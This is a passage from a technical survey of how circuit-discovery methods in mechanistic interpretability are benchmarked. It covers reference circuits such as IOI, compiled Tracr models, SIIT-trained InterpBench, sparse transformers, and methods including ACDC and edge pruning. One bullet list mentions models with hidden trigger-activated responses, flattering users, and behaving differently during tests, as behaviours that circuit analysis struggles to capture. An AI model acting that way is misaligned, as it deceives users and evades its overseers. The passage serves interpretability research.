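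Conmy and colleagues also published code that lists the edges of the reference circuits. Anyone with a new method could use it to compare their results with several published circuits, without first deciding how to turn each paper's diagrams into edges. Using the code also meant accepting Conmy and colleagues' decisions, such as the compromise over Greater-Than.

IOI has been used the longest. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) trace its use from the original paper through ACDC in 2023 and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* in 2024 to the MIB benchmark in 2025. In *IBCircuit*, Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested their method mainly on IOI and Greater-Than, choosing tasks with earlier studies "for fair comparison with previous work". This is sensible for any one paper, because a new method's results mean little without a baseline.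 But each such paper adds another baseline on the same tasks, which gives later papers more reason to use them.

The pattern has continued in more recent papers. Zheng and colleagues used IOI and acronyms because earlier researchers had studied both in depth. They ran their method on GPT-2 and on newer Llama and Qwen models with one to two billion parameters, but checked which heads it recovered only in GPT-2, because the published circuits are for that model. They reported the share of the IOI circuit that each method found, and their own method recovered four of the eight acronym heads.

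Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used a larger set of twelve tasks, but these cover only six distinct kinds. They sorted ten of the tasks into four families: two versions of Greater-Than, three of subject-verb agreement, two of factual recall and three about gender. The other two tasks, IOI and coloured objects, are each a separate kind.

IOI also kept a special status in their paper. Six of the seven attention heads that their method identified as specific to IOI belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues published. The paper calls this "the strongest external validation available" for unsupervised methods like theirs, arguing that IOI was not a target. The match is real evidence because the method did not use the published list of heads, but IOI was one of the twelve tasks they ran it on. They could make this check only because IOI has such a detailed published circuit.

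Rai and colleagues used GPT-2 small and larger Llama and Qwen models, with seven to eight billion parameters, on four tasks they describe as common in earlier circuit research. The tasks were IOI, addition, sequence completion (another name for induction) and entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, instead trained tiny models specifically to do IOI.

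### What makes a task convenient

Most metrics compare scores at a single position, so the answer has to fit in one token. Zheng and colleagues kept only IOI names, places and objects that are single tokens in each model's vocabulary. For acronyms, they kept only words that split into exactly two tokens, the first a capital letter, and dropped any letter that had no such words. Rai and colleagues likewise limited addition to single-token numbers. The examples in a task therefore depend on the tokenizer and can differ between models.

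Templates supply as many prompts as a researcher wants, with each kind of word in a predictable place. Researchers can easily rely on very few templates. Conmy and colleagues used 50 IOI sentences from a single template, and Zheng and colleagues also used one template.

Templates also make it easier to write **counterfactual prompts**. A good counterfactual prompt keeps everything irrelevant to the task the same, including the length and token boundaries. In Greater-Than, writing one means changing two digits. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that this is much harder for natural text or for behaviour with several steps.

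Their method and IBCircuit don't need counterfactual prompts to find a circuit, so in principle both could work on such behaviours. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues still score their results by patching between normal and counterfactual prompts, which limits them to tasks where such pairs exist. Testing on other tasks would also require an evaluation that doesn't use counterfactuals.

Circuit discovery can take a lot of computing, which is a reason to use small models. One ACDC run on IOI took eight minutes on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, but some larger runs took several hours. Zheng and colleagues worked mostly on GPUs with 16 GB of memory. When they ran ordinary activation patching on a Qwen model of 1.7 billion parameters, they completed only one of three planned runs within their 48-hour limit. Using small models is then a reason to choose simple tasks, because small models do little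 else reliably.

An existing reference circuit is the hardest of these conditions to meet for a new task, because someone must first analyse the model by hand. A researcher who picks a new behaviour can still measure faithfulness, but can't check the method's result against an earlier analysis.

These conditions are not absolute. Greater-Than accepts many right answers, induction uses natural text, and KL divergence works without a chosen right and wrong token. The ACDC paper also includes a task that had no published circuit at the time, predicting the pronoun after "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't". *Beyond Patching* includes a version of that task among its twelve. So far, though, the set has grown mostly by adding short prompts with one-token answers.

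Several kinds of behaviour are hard to fit into this format:

- **Long outputs**, such as a proof, a plan or a working program. The behaviour is spread over hundreds of tokens, and each one changes the input for the next.
- **Open-ended responses**, such as advice or a summary. Many different answers are acceptable, and there may be no single token that separates a good one from a bad one.
- **Rarely triggered behaviour**, such as a hidden response to an unusual instruction. Researchers may not know the trigger, and without it they can't write hundreds of prompts that produce the behaviour.
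- **Unreliable behaviour**, which a model shows on some prompts but not on others that look the same. Rai and colleagues use only tasks that a model performs with reasonable accuracy, because they consider circuit analysis meaningful only for reliable behaviour.
- **Behaviour that depends on broad context**, such as flattering a user or changing conduct during a test. Changing one word may not remove the relevant information, and rewriting the whole prompt changes much else besides.
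- **Abilities that small models lack**, such as carrying out a long task with software tools. There is no circuit for these in GPT-2 small.

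## Building models whose circuit is known

Published circuits such as those for IOI and Greater-Than may be wrong, so researchers also test methods on models built to have a known circuit. They can build one by calculating its weights from a program, which gives more certainty about the circuit, or by training a network to follow the program, which gives weights more like a real model's.

### RASP, a programming language for transformers

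*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language in which every operation corresponds to something that a transformer's layers can do. RASP leaves out things that ordinary programs can do but transformers can't, such as repeating a step until some condition holds. A RASP program works on whole sequences at once. It starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions (0, 1, 2 and so on), and every sequence it computes has the same length as these.

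Some operations treat each position separately, such as adding 1 to every number or checking whether each token is "x". These correspond to MLPs. Moving information between positions takes a pair of operations that together correspond to an attention head:

- **Select** compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition. The result is a grid of true and false values, with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that could supply it. The grid corresponds to the head's attention pattern.
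- **Aggregate** takes the grid and a sequence of values. For each row, it averages the values in the columns marked true. This corresponds to what the head carries over.

RASP also has an operation called selector_width, which counts the true entries in each row. For example, a program can use it to count how often each token occurs.

The following program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

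```python
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The second makes each position select itself and all earlier positions. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input a, x, b, x, it works out like this:

| Position | Token | is_x | Values averaged | Result |
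|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | x | 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | b | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

Sorting, counting and bracket matching all have short RASP programs, but Weiss and colleagues point out that nobody can write a language model by hand in any programming language. So known circuits written in RASP are limited to algorithms that a person can write by hand.

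### Tracr, from program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer. Tracr does this in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. List the values that each node could produce. The list is finite because the vocabulary is finite and inputs have a maximum length.
3. Translate each node separately. An operation on single positions becomes an MLP, and a select with its aggregate becomes an attention head.
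4. Assign the components to layers so that each one comes after those it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and stack the components into a model.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

Compiling the program for the fraction of "x" gives a model with two attention layers and two MLPs. The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve of them hold the input (the token, its position and a constant), one holds is_x, and one holds the result. Only two of the four layers do any work:

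- Attention layer 1 does nothing. It is there because the architecture has to start with an attention layer.
- MLP 1 reads the token and writes a 1 into the is_x dimension wherever the token is "x".
- The head in attention layer 2 attends equally to the current position and all earlier ones. It averages their is_x values and writes the result, which is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 for the input above.
- MLP 2 does nothing.

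A real attention head gives every position some weight, because the softmax function that computes attention never outputs exactly zero. Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100, so the unselected positions get almost no weight. If a row selects no positions, the head attends to a marker at the start of the sequence.

The reference circuit follows from the program. MLP 1 uses the tokens from the embedding. The head uses the positions from the embedding for its queries and keys, and is_x from MLP 1 for its values. The output uses the result from the head. If a discovery method returns a circuit that includes attention layer 1 or leaves out MLP 1, that circuit is wrong.

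Compiled models were slow to spread because RASP is hard to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, published 121 RASP programs and their compiled transformers. They first asked GPT-4 to write each program, which gave 49 correct ones, and wrote the other 72 by hand. They checked each program, and then its compiled transformer, against an equivalent Python function on 1,000 inputs. Most of the programs have 3 to 10 RASP functions, but the longest has 43. The largest model has 2.7 million parameters.

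### Why compiled weights are too easy

Compiled weights differ from learned ones in ways that make a circuit easier to find. Most compiled weights are zero, so most possible connections carry nothing. Each variable also has its own dimensions throughout the network, even if only one layer uses it. Trained networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which forces the features to overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and compiled models have none. A compiled model also contains only one program, so it has no parts serving other tasks that could be mistaken for the circuit.

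RASP programs also compute differently from language models. A RASP head either selects a position or ignores it, and the program produces one definite output. Circuits in language models often raise or lower the probability of a word by degrees, as the name movers and negative heads do in IOI. Lindner and colleagues note that RASP can't express this kind of computation.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, showed that compiled weights are regular enough for another transformer to often recover the program from them. They trained this decompiler on about 533,000 randomly generated programs and their compiled weights. On 1,000 new models, 73% of the programs it produced did the same thing as the original, and 26% matched it exactly. Nobody has a comparable decompiler for language models. Thurnherr and Riesen say that compiled weights are very different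 from learned ones, and their decompiler was about a thousand times larger than the models it could decompile.

Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum bar. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that these models are still useful because a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. This is reasonable but not certain, since Lindner and colleagues point out that a method could conceivably rely on features that real models have and compiled models lack. Failure on a compiled model is a strong warning about a method, but it doesn't prove that the method would fail on a language model. Thurnherr and Scheurer consider TracrBench suitable for testing methods but not for developing them, since a method tuned on such sparse weights might work on nothing else.

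### What compression changes

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They put a single matrix between the stream and every layer, so that the layers read from and write to a smaller space. They trained only this matrix. The training loss penalised differences from the original model in the final output and in the output of each layer.

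For the fraction of "x", the stream could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting performance. With 8 dimensions, the important variables (whether the token is "x", is_x and the result) mostly kept their own dimensions. The compression discarded the dimensions for "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need, and introduced some superposition by making the position dimensions overlap. Lindner and colleagues could see which variables overlapped because they knew the original variables.

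Compression does not change the model's layout or the frozen weights of its heads and MLPs, and layers that did nothing still do nothing. Gupta and colleagues point out that components that are entirely zero stay in the model, and that discovery methods can easily rule them out.

Compression can also make the original program a less accurate description of the model. Lindner and colleagues compressed a sorting program that first computes each number's target position and then moves the number there. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The compiled model had a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed one seemed to encode the position as a single number. The program still describes the steps in the right order,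 but no longer describes exactly what passes between them.

### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Weiss and colleagues had already tried a simple way to train a network to work like a given program. Their program counted, for each token, how many different tokens occurred as often as it did. They trained a two-layer transformer on the same task and added a penalty for attention patterns that differed from the program's. The network reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention patterns looked like the program's. But attention patterns only show where a head gets its information, so they can't confirm that the head reads the same information as the program.

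Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, based the training on interventions instead. Their method is called interchange intervention training, or IIT. It requires an algorithm, a network, and a map that assigns each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network. A training step goes like this:

1. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
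2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it has on the source. Record the output.
3. Make the same swap in the network, by patching the part that the map assigns to that variable.
4. Adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to the algorithm's.

In symbols, the loss is

L_IIT = Σ Loss(A(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s))

where the sum runs over pairs of a base b and a source s. A is the algorithm, N the network, V the variable, and Π(V) the part of the network that stands for it. The arrow means "takes the value it has on". If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, each swap of a mapped variable has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. Researchers measure partial success by interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the two outputs agree.

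Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network for the logical AND of two inputs, p and q, each of which is 1 if true and 0 if false. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which is correct for all four possible inputs. The map matches h₁ to p and h₂ to q. Suppose only q is true in the base and only p is true in the source. If p takes its source value, both are true, so the algorithm outputs "true". In the network, replacing h₁ with its source value gives h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5, which sum to 0.95, so the output is "false". When both inputs are true, the small amounts of p in h₂ and q in h₁ normally bring the sum above 1, but the swap removes them.

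Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the intervention accuracy is 81.25% even though the ordinary accuracy is 100%. A single training update raised the intervention accuracy to 100%. IIT was meant to help vision and language models generalise by giving them a sensible internal structure. Because it installs a chosen structure, it can also produce test cases for circuit discovery.

### Why the circuit needs a stricter loss

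For a reference circuit to be correct, the parts of the network outside it must also have no effect on the output. IIT can't ensure this because it never intervenes on the parts that the map leaves out. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with an algorithm that computes 3x + 2 and a three-node network in which only one node belongs to the circuit.

Suppose node A computes 3x + 2, node B computes x, node C computes −x, and the output is the sum of all three. B and C cancel, so the network always outputs the correct answer, 3x + 2. It also passes every test that IIT applies. With a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 4, patching A gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, the correct value of 3 × 4 + 2. But patching B alone gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5, so B has a real effect on the output although the reference circuit leaves it out. A discovery method that reported B would be correct about the network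 but would still score lower.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), the version that Gupta and colleagues developed, adds a second loss:

L_strict = Σ Loss(y_b, N(b; U ← s))

Here U is a node outside the circuit and y_b is the right answer for the base. Patching U should not affect the output, so the loss penalises any change in it. In the example, patching B moved the output from 5 to 8, so training would reduce B's influence. A third loss, which Geiger and colleagues had also used, keeps the network accurate without interventions.

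Gupta and colleagues compared IIT and SIIT on 16 tasks. In the models trained with IIT, several nodes outside the circuit clearly affected the output. In the SIIT models, patching a node outside the circuit changed the output at most 9% of the time, and for most such nodes it never did.

The strict loss still allows a node outside the circuit to make a constant contribution. Suppose A computes only 3x and B always adds 2. Patching B from another input has no effect, because B has the same value on every input. The model therefore passes, even though part of the calculation happens outside the circuit.

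### How Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench

InterpBench is a collection of 86 semi-synthetic models. For 85 of them, the algorithm is a compiled RASP program. Of these programs, 59 come from TracrBench, and Gupta and colleagues generated the other 26 with GPT-4. The tasks include computing the running fraction of "x", removing repeated tokens, and detecting spam from keywords.

Gupta and colleagues trained a new transformer to implement the algorithm of each compiled model. The new transformer has up to four heads per layer, while the compiled models usually have one or two. They assigned each head of the compiled model to a random head in the same layer, and the strict loss kept the other heads out of the computation. A discovery method therefore has to pick the right heads from a set whose weights all look ordinary. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

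They evaluated 16 of these models in detail. They had trained each one until it reached 100% on both interchange intervention accuracy and its strict counterpart, which is the percentage of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. Most of the 69 models they added later reached at least 99.9% on both.

The remaining model has six layers of four heads and does IOI with a simplified, three-step circuit. One component finds the position of a repeated name, another passes on which name to avoid, and a third raises the logits of all the other names. The circuit has no backup or negative heads. Each step corresponds to a whole layer, so the known circuit doesn't distinguish between heads in the same layer. Finding this circuit doesn't test whether a method can find the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues later included an InterpBench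 model in their MIB benchmark.

### How realistic the trained models are

Gupta and colleagues tested how realistic their models were by comparing them with "natural" models trained on the same tasks without a prescribed circuit. One test compared histograms of the models' weights for the task of computing the running fraction of "x". Another ran ACDC at many thresholds, replaced the nodes it rejected with their averages, and recorded the model's accuracy each time. If a model resembles the natural one, its accuracy should rise and fall with the natural model's as the threshold changes.

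| Model | Divergence of weights from the natural model (one task) | Correlation of accuracy with the natural model (average of five tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The divergence is a KL divergence, so 0 would mean identical histograms. Trained models are much more realistic than compiled ones by both measures. Plain IIT does slightly better than SIIT, which might mean that the strict loss makes models slightly less realistic, but Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support that conclusion.

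The comparison shows only that SIIT models resemble other small transformers trained on one algorithmic task. Another result from the same paper suggests that they don't resemble language models. Gupta and colleagues patched single nodes in their IOI model and in GPT-2 small, leaving out GPT-2's first MLP. In the IOI model, patching a node in the circuit changed the answer between 48% and 100% of the time, and patching one outside it almost never did. In GPT-2 small, patching a node in the published circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for nodes outside it. Some nodes outside that circuit had more effect than some inside it.

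A circuit is much easier to find when each of its parts is indispensable and no other component matters. InterpBench models have realistic weights, but their circuits are unrealistically clear-cut in this way. In GPT-2 small, more components contribute to the task and some have backups, so it is less clear which ones belong to the circuit.

### Where InterpBench's answer key is unreliable

The known circuits in InterpBench are reliable when a researcher patches one node at a time with its activation from another input, because Gupta and colleagues trained the models with this kind of patching. They are less reliable under other kinds of ablation.

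Zero ablation gives the clearest failures. In the model that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, setting a node outside the circuit to zero typically changed 75% of the outputs, and zeroing one such node changed all of them. In the spam model, zeroing the circuit's own nodes changed nothing. About half of the 16 models had no such problem outside the circuit. The strict loss permits constant contributions, and zeroing a node removes them, which probably explains part of the effect. Gupta and colleagues note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

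**Ablating everything outside the circuit at once** is a more serious problem, because researchers usually measure faithfulness this way. Gupta and colleagues replaced every node outside the circuit with its average, a change that had almost no effect when made one node at a time. The 14 models that choose between categories kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. But in the model that computes the running fraction of "x", no outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and only 84% were within 0.25, which is a large tolerance for a number between 0 and 1. The circuit that this model was trained to have would therefore fail a faithfulness test of this kind.

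Gupta and colleagues attribute such drops to activations the model never normally has. Training may also have contributed, since the strict loss for these 16 models patched only one node outside the circuit at a time. For the 69 later models, it patched a random half of those nodes together.

The reference circuit can also include too much. One of the 16 tasks is to repeat the input, and at least one node in that model's reference circuit had no measurable effect when patched. A method that reasonably left it out would lose points.

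Another weakness of the SIIT models is their gradients, which Gupta and colleagues found to be very small, possibly because they had trained the models to 100%. Several discovery methods use gradients to estimate the effect of a patch without performing it, so small gradients may put some of them at a disadvantage unrelated to how well they would work on a language model.

SIIT also controls only whole attention heads, not their separate query, key and value inputs, so nobody knows which of these inputs a trained head depends on. Gupta and colleagues therefore scored methods on whole heads, even though the methods work with the separate inputs.

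### Several circuits in one model, several programs for one task

Each InterpBench model has only one circuit, but a component in a language model may be part of many. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) trained models that each contain several known circuits. They designed four simple tasks, two of them about matching brackets, and checked that a transformer could learn each circuit separately. They then used SIIT to train several circuits into one model, where the circuits share an MLP but have separate attention heads.

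Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed the training to prevent hidden backups like those GPT-2 small has for IOI. Suppose two heads outside the circuit both copy what a head inside it does. If the strict loss patches only one of them at a time, a later MLP could learn to ignore whichever head disagrees with the other two, and the loss would not penalize this backup. They therefore patched each unused node with a probability of 50%, often several at once. The later InterpBench models use the same change. They were guessing that backups could form, and did not show that the earlier models had them.

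The true circuit in these models is known at the level of heads and MLPs, including the fact that one MLP serves several tasks, but not at the level of neurons. Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped that sharing an MLP would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, but they ran out of time to check. The models are public under the name *polysemantic benchmarks*, so others can test this.

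*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses a single task and varies the algorithm that solves it. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and used a technique from Gupta and colleagues to produce 100 models from each program. All 600 models are at least 96% accurate.

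Since all the models do the same task, it is hard to tell from their answers which program a model contains. Sun and Toneva used these models to test a score that compares two models' internal activations to measure whether they use the same algorithm. The average score was 0.43 for two models with different sorting programs and 0.01 for a sorting model and a counting model. Circuit discovery methods could be tested in the same way. If a method returned similar circuits for sorting and counting models, its circuits would reflect the task the models share rather than the program each one uses.

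### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. They did not prescribe any circuit, but hoped that the circuits that emerged would be simple enough to read. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

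To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performed well when every other node was fixed at its average activation. A node can be a single neuron or a single channel that a layer reads or writes, so it is much smaller than an attention head. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

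One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.
3. This value determines which mark the model predicts.

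Gao and colleagues used another circuit, which closes nested lists, to predict a mistake the model would make. The model measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole context. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. They found that the model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

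These are among the most complete circuit descriptions for any model trained on real text, but the circuits are published rather than known, because Gao and colleagues found them after training with their own search method and then removed some leftover nodes by hand. They also say that setting the other nodes to their average activations is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

The zeros provide part of an answer key. If the weight between two nodes is zero, there is no direct edge between them, and a method that reports one is wrong. The nonzero weights are harder to judge. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested a sample of nonzero MLP weights. They removed each weight, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed only if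 it also held on new text. About 15% of the sampled weights in a model from Gao and colleagues had a rule that passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. This still leaves about 85% of the sparse model's nonzero weights without a reliable description.

Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and they do not expect the approach to reach frontier models. As test cases, sparse models are most useful for checking whether a method finds a circuit that people have examined down to individual weights, in a model that learned its own way of doing the task.

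## Running the discovery methods

A discovery method takes a model's graph, a set of prompts and usually a metric, and returns either a subgraph or a score for every edge. Some methods patch each edge and rerun the model, while others estimate the patch's effect from gradients, learn which edges to keep, or measure how much each edge carries without intervening.

A tiny example brings out the differences. Two edges carry the values a and b into a component, and the metric is

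m = min(1, a + b)

On the normal prompt a and b are both 1, and on the counterfactual prompt both are 0. Either edge alone is enough to give m = 1. A minimal circuit therefore needs only one of them, but a full account of the mechanism includes both. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer that computes the same function and tried three methods on it, none of which returned both edges.

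### Patching every edge

The most direct method patches each edge in turn, replacing its value in a normal run with its counterfactual value, and keeps the edges whose patching changes the metric most.

In the example, setting a to 0 leaves m unchanged at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and so does setting b to 0. Both edges therefore score 0 and exact patching discards them, although patching them together would lower m to 0. Patching in the other direction would reveal them, because setting a to 1 in the counterfactual run raises m from 0 to 1. Real models also have this kind of redundancy, such as the backup heads in the IOI circuit.

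Exact patching needs one model run per edge. Mueller and colleagues gave it fewer prompts than the other methods in their benchmark because it was slow, and did not run it on their larger models.

### ACDC

ACDC also tests one edge at a time, but it makes each removal permanent before it tests the next edge:

1. Start with the full graph, and visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
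2. At each component, give one incoming edge its counterfactual value.
3. Measure the KL divergence from the full model's output. If the removal raised it by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Test the component's other incoming edges in the same way, then move on to the next component.

Suppose ACDC uses m in the example instead of KL divergence, with τ between 0 and 1. Removing a changes nothing, so ACDC deletes a. Removing b then lowers m from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps b. If it had tested b first, it would have kept a instead. Either circuit is sufficient, and which edge ACDC keeps depends only on the order of testing.

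Conmy and colleagues usually tested later layers before earlier ones, and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. On the induction task, they got better results by reversing the order of the heads. In the IOI circuit, the usual order puts six of the eight backup heads before any name mover, so ACDC tests those six while the name movers are intact and the backups have little effect.

### Estimating patches from gradients

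Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the thousands of runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, obtained it by applying an existing approximation to edges. A gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes when an activation starts to move. Multiplying that rate by the distance to the counterfactual activation estimates the effect of the whole patch. For an edge from component u to component v,

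score = (u′ − u) · ∇ᵥL

Here u and u′ are the sender's outputs on the normal and counterfactual prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiver's input on the normal prompt. The loss L is usually the task metric with its sign reversed, so a positive score means that removing the edge should hurt performance.

EAP gets all the outputs from two forward passes, one on each prompt, and all the gradients from one backward pass. These three passes are enough to score every edge, however many there are. EAP keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. ACDC tests each edge once, so its number of passes is closer to quadratic in the number of components, although Syed and colleagues describe it as exponential.

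In the example, a + b is 2 on the normal prompt, so a small change in either value leaves m at 1. The gradient is 0, so EAP scores both edges 0. Exact patching gave the same result, but the two methods can disagree. If b were 0.5 on the normal prompt, patching a would lower m from 1 to 0.5, while the gradient would still be 0.

KL divergence causes the same problem for every edge. The unpatched model's divergence from itself is 0, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is 0. Syed and colleagues therefore used task metrics such as logit difference.

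Even with a suitable metric, the estimates can be poor. On the docstring task, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. For the edges that Syed and colleagues examined, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial rate overstated the total change. EAP still matched the published circuits about as well as ACDC did.

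**EAP with integrated gradients** (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues introduced it in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. If x and x′ are the token embeddings of the normal and counterfactual prompts, the score with Z steps is

score = (u′ − u) · (1/Z) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/Z)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to Z

Suppose a and b in the example both rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the blend moves from the counterfactual prompt to the normal one. The gradient for each edge is 1 until the halfway point, where a + b reaches 1, and 0 after that. Its average is 1/2, so each edge scores 1/2 and EAP-IG keeps both. With the five steps that Hanna and colleagues used, only the first two have a nonzero gradient, so each edge scores 0.4.

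Each edge would also score 1/2 if the component needed both of them, so this score doesn't show that the edges are redundant. With m = max(0, a + b − 1), the gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, which averages to 1/2.

EAP-IG works with KL divergence, because the model's output on a blended prompt differs from its output on the normal one. In theory it takes Z times as long as EAP. Another version blends the components' outputs instead of the embeddings, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers, from 5 to about 60 for GPT-2 small. This slower version can also lose the advantage on redundant edges. If it blended one layer at a time and the two edges came from different layers, b would stay at 1 while a moved, so a + b would never fall below 1 and both edges would score 0 again.

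Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact patching on six tasks. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and its top-ranked edges generally matched exact patching's better than EAP's did only among roughly the first 50. Close agreement with exact patching isn't always desirable, since exact patching gives redundant edges a score of 0.

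A list of high-scoring edges may not form a connected circuit. Hanna and colleagues therefore removed components that had no incoming or no outgoing edges. On subject-verb agreement, this left EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty. The other methods avoided the problem by giving a high score to the edge from the input embedding to the first MLP. Hanna and colleagues also found that a greedy search for edges gave more faithful circuits than taking the top-scoring edges.

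### Learning which edges to keep

Mask-based methods give each component or edge a number z between 0 and 1. The component or edge then passes on a blend of its normal and counterfactual activations, with z = 1 giving only the normal activation and z = 0 only the counterfactual one. Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers together while the model's own weights stay fixed. The training objective rewards output close to the full model's and penalises keeping too many components or edges. After training, the method rounds each number to 0 or 1.

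Subnetwork probing learns one number per component. Conmy and colleagues adapted it from a method for finding linguistic information in a model. They dropped the original probe, trained the numbers using KL divergence, and blended in counterfactual activations instead of zeros. Because the method can't remove individual edges, its circuit contains every edge between the components it keeps.

Edge pruning gives each edge its own number. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, computed the input to a component as

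Σⱼ [zⱼ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼ) y′ⱼ]

where yⱼ and y′ⱼ are the normal and counterfactual outputs of each earlier component j. In an ordinary transformer, all components read from one running sum. Here each has its own blend, so the model must keep every earlier output in memory separately. Bhaskar and colleagues needed 32 H100s, which are data-centre GPUs, to run the method on CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.87 million edges.

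They drew the masks from a random distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1, and during training they raised the target share of edges to remove. It was hard to remove enough edges with edge masks alone, so they added a second set of masks that can switch off all of a component's outgoing edges at once.

In the example, the masks turn the metric into min(1, zₐ + z_b), so any pair of masks that sums to at least 1 preserves the behaviour. A penalty on the number of edges favours keeping one edge, chosen by chance, and dropping the other. A penalty on the sum of the masks doesn't favour this, because it is the same for masks of 0.5 and 0.5 as for 1 and 0. Rounding the 0.5 masks could then keep both edges or neither.

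Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, were concerned that masks adjusted directly by training can settle at whatever partial strength works best, without fully removing or keeping any edge. Their alternative, uniform gradient sampling, learns the probability that each edge belongs in the circuit. To estimate an edge's effect, it samples which other edges are present, sets that edge to a random strength between 0 and 1, and takes the gradient with respect to that strength.

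Suppose b is present with probability p. When b is present, a has no effect, and when b is absent, the gradient for a is 1. The average gradient for a is therefore 1 − p, so a matters less as b becomes more likely to be kept. With a moderate penalty per edge, training thus tends to keep only one of them. Mueller and colleagues found that the method's memory use became unmanageable on larger models.

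Bhaskar and colleagues timed three methods on IOI with GPT-2 small, using one H100 for each run:

| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 11.3 hours | Not run |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 43 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 46 minutes | 49 minutes | 51 minutes |

EAP is by far the fastest on a small dataset. Its running time grows with the number of prompts, while edge pruning ran for a fixed number of training steps. In the largest test, both methods processed nearly every prompt once, so the difference in running time there is probably due more to how the two programs handle batches than to the methods themselves.

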